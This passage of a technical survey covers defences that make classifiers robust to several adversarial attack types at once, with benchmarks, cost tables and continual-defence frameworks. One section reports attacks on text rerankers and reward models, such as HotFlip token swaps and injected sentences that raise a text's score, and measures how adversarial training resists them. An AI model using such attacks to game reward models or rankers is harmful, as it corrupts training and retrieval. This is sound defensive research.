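### RAMP: keeping the old robustness while adding the new

Jiang and Singh found that a model trained only on ℓ∞ attacks loses much of its robustness to them within the first epoch of fine-tuning, whether the fine-tuning uses ℓ1 attacks alone or E-AT. Their method, RAMP, adds a term to the loss to try to prevent this.

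For each picture, RAMP runs both an ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 attack. The first part of the loss is ordinary MAX over the two. The second applies only to pictures that the model still classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack, and penalises any difference between its predictions for the two attacked versions:

loss = MAX loss + λ · KL(prediction under ℓ∞, prediction under ℓ1)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. Suppose there are only two classes, and the model gives "truck" a probability of 0.7 under the ℓ∞ attack and 0.4 under the ℓ1 attack. The divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6), or about 0.18. Pictures that the model already misclassifies under the ℓ∞ attack are left out because their wrong predictions are not worth copying.

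Jiang and Singh choose the two attacks whose balls have the largest volumes, which they say are ℓ∞ and ℓ1 at the usual CIFAR-10 radii. By the standard volume formulas, however, the ℓ2 ball is larger than the ℓ1 ball in 3,072 dimensions, so their rule would give ℓ∞ and ℓ2. Croce and Hein's convex hull gives a better reason for choosing ℓ∞ and ℓ1.

RAMP's second component aims to preserve clean accuracy. In every epoch, it trains one copy of the model on clean pictures and another on attacked ones, starting both from the same weights. It then mixes part of the clean update into the adversarial one, layer by layer, leaving out the clean update in layers where the two don't point in broadly the same direction. On a ResNet-18, the clean epoch takes about 6 seconds, compared with 78 for standard adversarial training.

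RAMP is slower than E-AT because it runs two attacks per picture. Jiang and Singh timed both methods and MAX on one A100 graphics card.

| Seconds per epoch | E-AT | RAMP | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 78 | 157 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 334 | 660 | 1,048 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 3,486 | 7,258 | 10,330 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15,656 | 35,038 | 41,689 |
| ImageNet, transformer | 38,003 | 81,279 | 101,646 |

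RAMP takes about twice as long as E-AT and 16% to 37% less time than MAX. On ImageNet, one epoch with the transformer takes nearly 23 hours.

### The best union accuracies

RAMP's large models were all fine-tuned from ℓ∞ specialists. The best of them reach the highest union accuracies of these methods at the usual radii, 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet. Here "extra data" means 500,000 images beyond the CIFAR-10 training set.

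| Starting model | Extra data | E-AT | RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | No | 41.6% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-20 | No | 45.1% | 46.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (Carmon and colleagues) | Yes | 47.9% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (Gowal and colleagues) | Yes | 50.5% | 52.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | Yes | 51.6% | 53.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | No | 17.8% | 20.9% |
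| ImageNet, XCiT-S | No | 23.4% | 29.1% |

Extra data seems to matter more than model size. The WideResNet-70-16 has about 267 million weights, over seven times as many as the WideResNet-28-10, but scores only 0.4 points higher than the better of the two smaller models. The WideResNet-34-20, trained without extra data, scores six points lower than both smaller models.

RAMP leads E-AT by around two points in most of the CIFAR-10 rows. The 4.8-point lead in the third row needs checking, because Jiang and Singh list the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracies, 55.9% and 74.7%, for RAMP on two different starting models.

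The ImageNet results for E-AT also differ between papers. Croce and Hein had reported 21.7% and 26.7% on the same two starting models, about four and three points more than Jiang and Singh measured. For the ResNet-50, Croce and Hein's figure is even higher than RAMP's 20.9%. Jiang and Singh used the full AutoAttack, while Croce and Hein used only its two PGD-based attacks, which may explain part of the gap.

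More recent papers use settings that don't allow a direct comparison. *Generalist++* (2025) compares its method with AVG, MSD, E-AT and RAMP, but defines "union" as the average of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracy, which leaves out ℓ1.

In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) combine parts of several robust models in one network. They report true union accuracies of 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, which are more than two points higher than MSD's on both datasets. They did not compare their method with E-AT or RAMP, and their ℓ1 radius on ImageNet-100 was 75, much smaller than the 255 used on full ImageNet.

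A defender could probably do better than 53.3% on CIFAR-10 today. Jiang and Singh started from a 2020 WideResNet-70-16 with 65.6% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, almost ten points below the best model on the current leaderboard. Testing this by fine-tuning a newer specialist would take little compute.

### What the savings cost

The CIFAR-10 runs in which Croce and Hein found MAX and MSD about equal are the most useful for judging what is lost with the faster methods. The table adds those methods, also trained from scratch, and the training times on one V100 card.

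| Method | ResNet-18: union | Seconds per epoch | WideResNet-28-10: union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 40.4% | 161 | 45.7% | 925 |
| E-AT | 42.4% | 160 | 46.4% | 921 |
| Learned noise | – | – | 43.3% | 1,500 |
| MSD | 43.9% | 306 | 46.9% | 1,554 |
| MAX | 44.0% | 466 | 47.4% | 2,479 |
| AVG | 40.1% | 479 | 45.1% | 2,771 |

Random sampling does at least as well as AVG in a third of the time, so there is little reason to still use AVG. E-AT also takes about a third of the time that MAX does, but it scores 1.6 points lower on the smaller network and 1.0 lower on the larger. These gaps are small but probably real, because MAX and MSD both score higher than E-AT on both networks.

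E-AT does not seem to make models less robust to unfamiliar attacks than MAX or MSD does. Croce and Hein tested the WideResNet-28-10 models against eight attack types absent from their training, including fog, snow and small patches. Union accuracy over the eight was 15.9% for E-AT, 15.3% for MAX and 12.9% for MSD.

Croce and Hein used the same architectures, number of epochs and ten attack steps for every method, but trained the older methods with weaker attacks. They used APGD, the version of PGD from AutoAttack that sets its own step sizes, for E-AT, random sampling and the specialists, and ordinary PGD and SLIDE for AVG, MAX and MSD. With APGD, MAX might have gained a point or more, so the faster methods may lose more union accuracy than the table shows. But E-AT could train for nearly three times as many epochs in the time MAX needs, and Croce and Hein did not test whether that would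 close the gap in union accuracy.

The comparison on MNIST is less even, because Croce and Hein trained E-AT and random sampling, which need less compute, themselves with 50 steps of the stronger ℓ1 attack, but used the MSD and MAX models released by Maini and colleagues. Union accuracy was 50.6% for E-AT, 53.9% for random sampling, 48.7% for MSD and 20.3% for MAX.

RAMP's advantage over MAX is also uncertain. For ResNet-18 models trained from scratch, Jiang and Singh copied the older methods' results from Croce and Hein, who had used the weaker attacks in training, but trained RAMP with APGD. RAMP reached 44.6% with λ = 5, but with the default λ = 2 it matched MAX's 44.0%. When they ran MAX themselves at two other sets of radii, RAMP led by 2.7 and 1.5 points with training from scratch but only by 0.1 and 0.3 after fine-tuning. They did not report MAX's accuracy on the largest CIFAR-10 models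 or on ImageNet, so it isn't clear whether RAMP's best results come from its new loss term or from running two attacks on every picture, as MAX does.

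## 2019 to 2026: separate robust models as a measuring standard and as components

A defender who deploys one model trained on several attack types may still want specialists, which are each trained on a single type. A specialist's accuracy gives an idea of how much robustness to an attack is achievable, and the defender can also combine several specialists into one system.

### How far a specialist's robustness carries over

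*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested specialists on attacks they had never trained on. It used ResNet-50 networks and full-resolution pictures from ImageNet-100. The five attack types were ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, an elastic warp similar to StAdv, and an attack that changes the numbers JPEG uses to encode a picture. Each type came in six or seven strengths, and the paper tested every specialist on all 32 resulting attacks.

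Robustness to warps transferred worst to other attack types. Training on stronger warps generally raised accuracy against strong warps but lowered it against all other attacks. The ℓ2 specialists transferred better. They were slightly less accurate than comparable ℓ∞ specialists under ℓ∞ attacks, but more accurate under everything else. A defender who can train only one specialist and doesn't know which attacks to expect is therefore probably better off training on ℓ2. Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results also favor ℓ2, with union accuracy of 20.9% for their ℓ2 specialist and 6.3% for their ℓ∞ specialist.

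How much robustness seems to carry over from one attack type to another depends on the attack strengths tested. To show this, Kang and colleagues left the weak warps out of one comparison. Training on any other attack type then appeared to give almost no protection against warps. With the weak warps included, the same models resisted many of them.

### Dividing by a specialist's accuracy

A raw accuracy of 40% could be excellent against a very strong attack and poor against a weak one. In a larger study a few months later, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, corrected for this by dividing a model's accuracy by what adversarial training on the same attack can reach. They call the result UAR, for unforeseen attack robustness. For a model M and an attack type A, tested at six strengths:

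UAR(A, M) = 100 × (mean accuracy of M over the six strengths) / (mean reference accuracy over the six strengths)

The reference accuracy at each strength is the highest accuracy that any model adversarially trained on A achieves at that strength. This example uses the published reference accuracies for ℓ∞ on ImageNet-100 and a made-up second model.

| ℓ∞ radius, out of 255 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Mean |
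|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference accuracy, % | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 66.9 | 40.1 | 12.9 | 60.5 |
| Example model, % | 80 | 74 | 60 | 40 | 12 | 1 | 44.5 |

The example model's UAR is 100 × 44.5/60.5, or about 74. Dividing at each strength and then averaging the six ratios would give 60. UAR gives more weight to weak attacks, where accuracies are high, so a model can score well while failing badly against strong ones.

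The reference accuracies are high partly because the attacks are targeted, and making the network give one particular wrong label is harder than making it give any wrong label. On CIFAR-10, the reference accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ radius is 71.3%, while Croce and Hein's ℓ∞ specialist had 48.1% accuracy in untargeted tests.

#### What the references cost

The study covered ten attack types, including fog, snow and a textured pattern called Gabor noise, all optimised to fool the network. Each attack had six strengths, giving 60 reference accuracies. The best model at a given strength had usually been trained at a higher one, so Kang and colleagues needed a wider range of training strengths than the 60 used for reference, and trained 87 models in total.

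One training run on ImageNet-100 took at least 192 hours on a V100 graphics card, so 87 runs would take at least 16,700 hours, or nearly two years on a single card. But anyone can reuse the published references. Scoring a new defence takes six tests per attack type at about an hour each, or 60 hours for all ten types. More long training runs are needed only when somebody adds an attack type, because it needs its own set of specialist models.

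For each dataset, the references all come from one architecture, and Kang and colleagues recommend keeping them fixed even when the defence uses a different one. This makes scores comparable, but a score can exceed 100 simply because the defender used a better architecture.

#### What the scores showed

Kang and colleagues also trained models with MAX on pairs of attack types. The table shows some of the scores, with a dash where they did not list one for the comparison.

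| Training on ImageNet-100 | UAR, ℓ∞ | UAR, ℓ1 | UAR, warps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 specialist | 59 | 87 | – |
| MAX on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 44 | 62 | – |
| Warp specialist | 31 | – | 91 |
| MAX on ℓ∞ and warps | 69 | – | 43 |

The ℓ1 specialist beats the first MAX model on both attacks, including the ℓ∞ attack, which only the MAX model was trained on. Even specialists score below 100 on their own attack, because each was trained up to one maximum strength, while the reference uses the best model at each strength. Fog is the most isolated attack, and only models trained on fog score well against it.

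The MAX models failed because they overfitted. The next table compares accuracy on attacked training pictures with accuracy on new ones, for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and fairly strong warps. The two MAX runs differ only in their random seed.

| Accuracy in %, training → new pictures | ℓ∞ | Warps |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ specialist | 81 → 74 | – |
| Warp specialist | – | 88 → 76 |
| MAX, first run | 90 → 35 | 89 → 74 |
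| MAX, second run | 89 → 47 | 90 → 44 |

The MAX models fit the training images at least as well as the specialists but scored up to 39 points lower on new images. With weaker attacks, MAX came close to the specialists, as it had in Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiments. How far a single model falls short therefore depends heavily on attack strength, and the gap of five to nine points that Tramèr and Boneh measured on CIFAR-10 and in one MNIST setting may not hold for stronger attacks.

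#### The 2023 version drops the references

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* in 2023 with a new benchmark on the full ImageNet. Its score, UA2, is a model's mean accuracy against eight attacks, each at a single medium strength. The accuracies are not divided by those of specialist models trained against each attack. Defenders may not train on the eight test attacks.

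An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 1.6%, an ℓ∞ specialist scored 10.0%, and an ℓ2 specialist again did better, at 13.9%. DINOv2, a large vision transformer without adversarial training, scored 27.7%.

The new score makes it much easier to add attacks, but a low accuracy is harder to interpret. The ℓ2 specialist kept 39.7% accuracy against the JPEG attack and 0.3% against one that overlays coloured polygons. Taken alone, the 0.3% could be due to a weak defence or to an attack that no model can resist. DINOv2 kept 46.2% against the polygons, so the attack can be resisted, but without a polygon specialist it isn't clear how much higher a model could go.

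### MultiRobustBench and the worst attack

*MultiRobustBench* (2023) returned to comparing models with the best achievable result. Its competitiveness ratio measures how close a model h comes to the best model in a set H of possible models. For a single attack P, this amounts to:

CR(h, P) = 100 × (accuracy of h under P) / (highest accuracy of any model in H under P)

Nobody can search all possible models, so a specialist trained on P is the natural estimate of the best one. The example below has one model and three attacks.

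| Attack | Model's accuracy | Best accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak ℓ2 | 72% | 80% | 90 |
| Strong ℓ∞ | 18% | 20% | 90 |
| Warps | 18% | 60% | 30 |

The ratios show that the model is already near the limit against the strong ℓ∞ attack, so a defender should work on the warps. Raw accuracy makes the two look equally serious. Separate ratios also reveal a single attack that the model handles badly, which UAR could hide by averaging over strengths.

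The benchmark also measures stability, or whether accuracy falls smoothly between attacks of similar difficulty. For example, a model trained at a radius of 0.50 shouldn't suddenly fail at 0.51. One proposed measure of an attack's difficulty is the lowest error any model can achieve against it, which again has to be estimated using specialist models.

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) report in *Position* that the best defence on the benchmark kept 3.30% robustness against its worst attack, below the 10% accuracy expected from random guessing among ten classes. They conclude that a single model is unlikely to resist all current and future attack types.

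The 3.30% alone does not show how much better a defence could do, because a benchmark with many attack types and strengths may include attacks that defeat even specialists. Worst-case accuracy would then be low for any model, and only a comparison with a specialist on that attack can distinguish a weak defence from an impossible task.

### Why two specialists together may resist neither attack

The simplest way to combine specialists is to average their predictions. For example, a system could give a picture of a truck to an ℓ∞ specialist and an ℓ1 specialist, then average their probabilities. Tramèr and Boneh warned that this may protect against neither attack type.

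| | ℓ∞ specialist: truck, cat | ℓ1 specialist: truck, cat | Average: truck, cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attack | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.05, 0.90 | 0.33, 0.60 |
| ℓ1 attack | 0.05, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.33, 0.60 |

Under each attack, one specialist is right but the other is more confident in the wrong answer, so the averaged prediction is "cat" both times. An attacker can fool the average by making just one specialist confident enough in the wrong answer.

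The same thing happens with ℓ∞ attacks of different strengths. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) uses 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 to compare a single ResNet-18, trained at radius 8/255, with two systems that each have about five times as many weights.

| Accuracy in % at ℓ∞ radius | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
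| Single specialist | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 | 11.2 million |
| Ensemble | 94.5 | 87.3 | 74.0 | 49.9 | 20.1 | 55.9 million |
| Mixture of Robust Experts | 84.5 | 77.1 | 72.8 | 63.1 | 41.2 | 55.9 million |

The ensemble does well on clean and weakly attacked pictures but keeps less than half of the single specialist's accuracy at the largest radius.

### Choosing or mixing specialists for each picture

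A system could avoid this problem by identifying the type of attack used on a picture. In PROTECTOR, from *Perturbation Type Categorization for Multiple Adversarial Perturbation Robustness* (Maini, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a router network predicts the attack type, and the specialist for that type then labels the picture.

An attacker can try to fool the router, but Maini, Chen and colleagues argue that this weakens the attack on the specialist. The usual CIFAR-10 radii illustrate the conflict:

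- An ℓ1 attacker has a budget of 12. To resemble an ℓ∞ attack, the change has to be spread over the whole picture, which leaves only about 1/255 for each of the 3,072 colour values. The ℓ∞ specialist trained against changes eight times as large.
- An ℓ∞ attacker can move each value by at most 8/255. To resemble a sparse ℓ1 attack, the attacker might change only 31 values. The total change is then about 1, and the ℓ1 specialist trained against a total of 12.

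Between these extremes, an attacker may find changes that confuse the router and still fool the chosen specialist. The argument also requires different attacks to produce recognisably different images. This condition fails in Tramèr and Boneh's toy model, where an attacked +1 example and an attacked −1 example can look identical. The 50% limit in that model applies to every classifier, including one with a router.

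Maini, Chen and colleagues report that PROTECTOR beat earlier methods by more than five points in union accuracy over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their tests included adaptive attackers, who know about both stages. Such attacks are hard to design well because the router makes a discrete choice, which gives PGD no gradient to follow. The attacker has to replace that choice with a smooth approximation, and a poor approximation would make the system look more robust than it is.

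Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2021) avoid the abrupt choice in *Mixture of Robust Experts*. A small gating network weights the specialists for each picture, and the system combines their outputs accordingly. One specialist can be an ordinary network for clean pictures. Cheng, Xu and colleagues train the gate and the specialists' last layers together on attacked pictures, so that the attack can follow gradients through the whole system.

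In Hou and Liu's comparison, the mixture did much better than the ensemble at the largest radius, but it did worse than the single specialist at every radius except zero, despite needing five times the storage. But the comparison comes from a paper promoting a rival method, and it varies only the strength of one attack type, whereas a mixture can gain more when its experts resist different types.

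### Averaging the specialists' weights

Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups*, combine specialists before deployment by averaging their weights:

θ = w∞ · θ∞ + w₂ · θ₂ + w₁ · θ₁, where w∞ + w₂ + w₁ = 1

If one connection has the weights 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 in the three specialists and the mixing shares are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, its weight in the combined network is 0.21.

Averaging weights would fail for specialists trained separately from random initialisations. Two such networks might both detect edges and colours but use different units for them, so averaging would blend an edge detector with a colour detector. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues therefore start from one robust model and fine-tune copies of it on the other norms, which keeps the units aligned.

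The averaged network can reportedly resist all three norms without training on them jointly. Changing each specialist's share in the average gradually shifts robustness from one norm to another, without further training. In some cases, the average beat a specialist on the attack that specialist was trained to resist. Running PGD on the averaged network attacks the whole system, so no hidden stage complicates the test. The method was built for ℓp norms, and specialists for warps or colour shifts may not average as well.

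The table compares the costs of combining n specialists of equal size.

| Method | Training | Networks to store | Networks run per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging predictions | n specialists | n | n |
| PROTECTOR | n specialists and a router | n + 1 | 2 |
| Mixture of Robust Experts | n specialists, then the gate and last layers | n and a small gate | n and the gate |
| Averaging weights | One full specialist and n − 1 fine-tuning runs | 1 | 1 |

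A model trained with MAX also needs only one network, but training it takes about as much computation as training n specialists. Averaging weights therefore takes the least computation of these options when fine-tuning is short. A defender who wants to change each network's share of the average later has to keep all n networks, but still runs only one.

### One model for a range of attack strengths

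A defender who wants a specialist for every strength of every attack type needs many models. Hou and Liu's own method, the Threat Conditional Network (TCN), replaces the set of strength specialists with a single network that takes the attack strength as an extra input. A small added network turns the strength into a scale and a shift for each channel of the main network's features. During training, the strength varies at random, with extra weight on clean pictures. The additions increase the number of weights by 4.6% and the computation per picture by less than 0.1%.

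Hou and Liu write that TCN "matches or surpasses" a full set of specialists. That is nearly true of their PGD results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but not of their AutoAttack results. Each specialist in the table was trained and tested at the same radius.

| Accuracy in % at ℓ∞ radius | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, specialists | 95.1 | 86.8 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 43.1 |
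| PGD, TCN | 93.9 | 87.5 | 80.5 | 66.4 | 45.2 |
| AutoAttack, specialists | 95.1 | 83.7 | 75.0 | 56.1 | 31.3 |
| AutoAttack, TCN | 93.9 | 84.3 | 73.9 | 54.7 | 25.3 |

At 8/255, TCN is two points ahead of the specialists under PGD but six points behind them under AutoAttack. On a WideResNet-28-10, it is 13 points behind, with 24.5% against 37.5%. TCN loses more accuracy than the specialists under the stronger test, which may be a sign of gradient masking. The specialists also set a low standard here, since Croce and Hein's ℓ∞ specialist kept 48.1% with the same architecture and radius.

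These results also assume that someone tells the network the true attack strength, which a real attacker would not reveal. If the network gets the setting for clean pictures during an 8/255 attack, its accuracy under PGD falls to 11.7%. Fixing the setting at 8/255 is safer, giving 87.4% accuracy on clean pictures and 45.2% under PGD at the largest radius. Hou and Liu leave detecting an unknown strength to future work.

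### Transfer between attack types in text models

Specialists for text have similar blind spots. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied three kinds of model that score text. Retrievers find passages relevant to a search query, rerankers put those passages in order, and reward models rate chatbot answers, often to train the chatbot.

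One group of attacks edits a bad text until it outscores a good one. HotFlip, for example, uses gradients to choose which tokens (words or parts of words) to swap. Another group inserts new content, such as an unrelated sentence in a relevant passage, and succeeds if the passage's score rises. Tamber and colleagues trained models on single attack types and on a combination of character and word edits, HotFlip, injection and projected gradient descent (PGD). For HotFlip, the table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average number of editing steps, counting each failed attack as 512 steps.

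| Training | Reranker: HotFlip | Reranker: sentence injection | Reward model: HotFlip | Reward model: sentence injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 97.9% (62) | 21.1% | 95.3% (94) | 2.33% |
| HotFlip | 88.3% (178) | 21.8% | 68.3% (258) | 2.04% |
| Injection | 100% (52) | 0.20% | 92.0% (142) | 0.03% |
| Combined | 94.5% (151) | 0.32% | 64.7% (272) | 0.03% |

Training rerankers on HotFlip attacks gave them no protection against injected sentences, and training them on injected sentences made HotFlip attacks slightly easier. For reward models, however, training on injected sentences also made HotFlip attacks take about 50% more steps.

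Models with combined training did almost as well as the specialists, and the combined reward model beat the HotFlip specialist against HotFlip. Combined training also took fairly little compute, because each text got only one randomly chosen edit or injection, much as in random sampling for images, plus a single PGD step. Average performance on ordinary tasks rose from 61.5 to 62.4 for rerankers and fell from 63.3 to 62.9 for reward models.

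The success rates are high partly because the attacks could use up to 256 candidate texts at each of 512 steps. Even so, no training method came close to stopping the word swaps proposed by a language model. These swaps succeeded at least 90% of the time against every model tested at this training strength.

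## 2023 to 2026: defences for attacks that arrive one after another

MAX, AVG and MSD need a complete list of attack types before training starts, but researchers keep developing new ones. A defender who trained a model in 2017 could not have included StAdv (2018) or ReColor (2019). Once the model is in use, the defender has to decide how and how quickly to respond to each new attack type.

Dai, Xiang and colleagues address this problem in *Position*, the 2024 paper that cites the 3.3% worst-case result from MultiRobustBench. They want researchers to judge a defence partly by how fast the defender can repair it.

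### Adversarial resilience

Dai, Xiang and colleagues call the broad goal adversarial resilience. It has four requirements:

- The error on clean inputs never exceeds a tolerance δ_c.
- The error under attack types that attackers have already used stays within a tolerance δ_k.
- When a new attack type appears, the error over the enlarged set stays within a looser tolerance δ_u.
- Within a time Δt of that appearance, the defender has a new model whose error over the enlarged set is at most δ_k.

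The defender has only the inputs that reach the deployed model. These come without true labels or clean originals, so the defender can't compute the usual training loss. An attacker who knows that the model learns from its inputs can also deliberately send misleading ones. A fast repair has to work with few examples, although adversarial training usually needs many.

### Continual adaptive robustness

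Continual adaptive robustness (CAR) is an easier version of the problem because the defender learns the definition of each new attack type, such as "all ℓ2 changes up to 0.5", and can run the attack on labelled training pictures. The defender therefore doesn't have to deal with missing labels or misleading inputs.

CAR uses two knowledge sets, K_attacker(t) and K_defender(t), which list the attack types each side knows at time t. The error over a set can be the average error, the union error, or the error when the attacker applies several attacks to one picture in sequence. The defender has to keep the clean error within δ_c at all times and also meet one of these limits:

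| Situation at time t | Limit |
|---|---|
| The attacker knows an attack type that the defender doesn't | Error over K_attacker at most δ_u |
| The defender learned of a new attack type less than Δt ago | Error over K_defender at most δ_u |
| Neither | Error over K_defender at most δ_k |

For example, a company deploys a classifier trained against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. The company tolerates a union error of up to 55% for known attack types and 85% for new ones, and allows seven days to recover.

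| Date | Event | Attacker knows | Defender knows | Highest allowed union error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The company deploys the model | ℓ∞, ℓ2 | ℓ∞, ℓ2 | 55% |
| 10 April | An attacker discovers StAdv and keeps it secret | ℓ∞, ℓ2, StAdv | ℓ∞, ℓ2 | 85% |
| 2 May | A research group publishes StAdv | ℓ∞, ℓ2, StAdv | ℓ∞, ℓ2, StAdv | 85% |
| 9 May | The seven days end | ℓ∞, ℓ2, StAdv | ℓ∞, ℓ2, StAdv | 55% |
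| 20 June | The company's own security team discovers ReColor | ℓ∞, ℓ2, StAdv | ℓ∞, ℓ2, StAdv, ReColor | 85% |
| 27 June | The seven days end | ℓ∞, ℓ2, StAdv | ℓ∞, ℓ2, StAdv, ReColor | 55% |

From 10 April to 2 May, the company doesn't know about StAdv, so it can't train against it. The model stays within the limit only if its ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training happens to help against warps. After 2 May, the outcome depends on how fast the company can train.

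As written, CAR allows more error on older attacks than resilience does. Between 2 and 9 May, it allows the error over all three attack types to reach 85%, even if most of that error comes from ℓ∞. A hurried update that lost much of the model's ℓ∞ robustness could therefore satisfy CAR for that week. Resilience would limit the error on the older attacks to 55% throughout.

The fixed tolerance δ_k also gets harder to meet as the number of attack types grows, so the company may eventually exceed 55% no matter how much computation it uses.

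### The "trivial defense" and its faults

Dai, Xiang and colleagues find two faults with what they call a "trivial defense" for CAR, which is to train a new model from scratch on every known attack type each time the list grows. Models trained on several attack types still do poorly on unfamiliar ones, so each new model is likely to be weak again when the next attack type arrives. Training from scratch is also slow, and the defender has only Δt to do it.

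They also consider deploying one model built to resist unfamiliar attacks and never updating it, but such models don't reach reasonable accuracy across a wide range of attacks either. Combining the two approaches could serve as a baseline, but they knew of no work that had tried it.

Training that takes less computation would address the second fault. Dai, Xiang and colleagues object that such methods generally lose accuracy and that nobody had tested them outside the ℓp family. They overlook an experiment in which Madaan and colleagues added a spatial attack, which is outside that family, to random sampling and got good results.

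### What repeated retraining costs

Let one unit be the computation needed to train one model against one attack type. With a K-step attack, that is K + 1 passes per batch. When the i-th attack type arrives, AVG trains on all i types and needs i units. Over n arrivals the total is

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 units

Training one new specialist per arrival takes n units in total. Retraining a single model with random sampling also takes about n units, because each batch uses only one attack type. The table shows the calculation for four arrivals and ten attack steps.

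| Passes per batch | AVG, from scratch | Random sampling, from scratch | One new specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| First arrival | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Second | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| Third | 33 | 11 | 11 |
| Fourth | 44 | 11 | 11 |
| Total | 110 | 44 | 44 |

MAX needs 104 passes, only slightly fewer than AVG. With eight arrivals, AVG would need 396 passes and the other two methods 88 each.

Whether the company meets the recovery deadline depends on how long the latest retraining takes, not on the total for all retrainings. If one unit takes the company two days, AVG needs six days to train on three attack types in May, which is within the seven-day limit, but eight days to train on four in June. Random sampling needs two days each time.

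The company could save computation by waiting until June and adding StAdv and ReColor together. AVG would then use six units in total instead of nine, but the model would stay exposed to StAdv for seven more weeks.

This count applies when all attacks have the same number of steps. Otherwise, the order of arrival matters, because AVG repeats an early attack in every later retraining. Suppose one of the four attacks has 20 steps, so a specialist against it needs 21 passes. AVG needs 150 passes in total if that attack arrives first and 120 if it arrives last. The four specialists need 54 in total in either case.

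The count also holds only if the number of epochs is the same each time. When four attack types are sampled at random, each gets only a quarter of the batches, so adding more types may eventually require more epochs.

For the specialists, the count leaves out storing four networks and choosing among them for each picture.

A defender could avoid most of the retraining by updating the existing model for a few epochs, as in the regularised fine-tuning that Dai and colleagues proposed in 2025. The updated model may lose robustness to earlier attacks, which is known as forgetting.

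### New attack types and new ways of searching

Other researchers treat each attack as a task in continual learning, the study of how a network can learn one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. However, many of their "new" attacks are new ways of searching a set of changes that the defender already trained against.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), for example, takes one step inside the ℓ∞ ball and PGD takes many, but at the same radius both search the same ball. A defender who learns about PGD after FGSM gains a better search method but no new attack type to add to K_defender.

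StAdv is a harder test for a model trained only on ℓ∞, because it permits changes that lie outside the ball.

### Replay without stored attacks

Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, used clean images, FGSM and PGD as their tasks. On CIFAR-10, both attacks had a radius of 8/255.

They considered training on all the attacks jointly, but noted that privacy rules may prevent the defender from keeping data from earlier attacks and that each training run takes more computation as the number of attacks grows. The privacy problem matters less in CAR, where a defender who still has the clean training pictures can generate the attacked ones again.

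Their method, AIR, keeps a frozen copy of the previous model instead of earlier attacked pictures. For each batch attacked in the new way, it does the following:

1. Train the new model on the attacked pictures as in ordinary adversarial training.
2. Add random noise to those pictures, then rotate, crop, flip or partly erase them. Train the new model to make the same predictions on the results as the old one.
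3. Blend pairs of attacked pictures, giving each between 30% and 70% of the weight, and match the old model's predictions on the blends too.
4. Penalise differences between the new model's predictions on the attacked pictures and on the altered versions from the second step.

For example, if the old model gives a blended image of a truck and a cat a probability of 0.5 for "truck" and 0.3 for "cat", the new model learns to give the same probabilities. This preserves some of the old model's behaviour without storing any attacks.

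The table compares AIR with ordinary adversarial training on the tasks in sequence and with joint training on all of them. All accuracies are for CIFAR-10 after the last task.

| Order of training | Test | Plain sequence | AIR | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, FGSM | PGD | 17.1% | 43.0% | 42.6% |
| | FGSM | 60.2% | 52.3% | 49.8% |
| PGD, FGSM, clean | PGD | 21.9% | 42.4% | 44.4% |
| | FGSM | 36.8% | 52.4% | 51.4% |
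| | Clean | 84.6% | 76.7% | 70.6% |

In the first sequence, after plain training, the model has 60.2% accuracy under the one-step attack FGSM and 17.1% under PGD, a stronger attack with the same perturbation limit. Zhou and Hua call this forgetting and suspect that the easier attack leads the model to overfit. It looks much like the catastrophic overfitting that Wong and colleagues found in single-step training. On MNIST, the gap was wider, with 97.0% accuracy under FGSM and 2.6% under PGD.

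A defender would have no reason to train on FGSM after PGD, because PGD training already covers the ball that FGSM searches and the second round only harms the model. In the more natural order of clean pictures, FGSM and then PGD, plain training ended with 70.9% clean accuracy and 44.0% under PGD, almost the same as joint training. Its accuracy under FGSM was lower, at 40.7% compared with 51.4% for joint training.

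Zhou and Hua describe joint training as an empirical upper bound, yet AIR exceeds it in several rows. They suggest that training on the earlier attacks is useful pre-training for the later ones. AIR's noise, blending and consistency penalty may also help by themselves, in which case joint training with the same additions would be a fairer bound.

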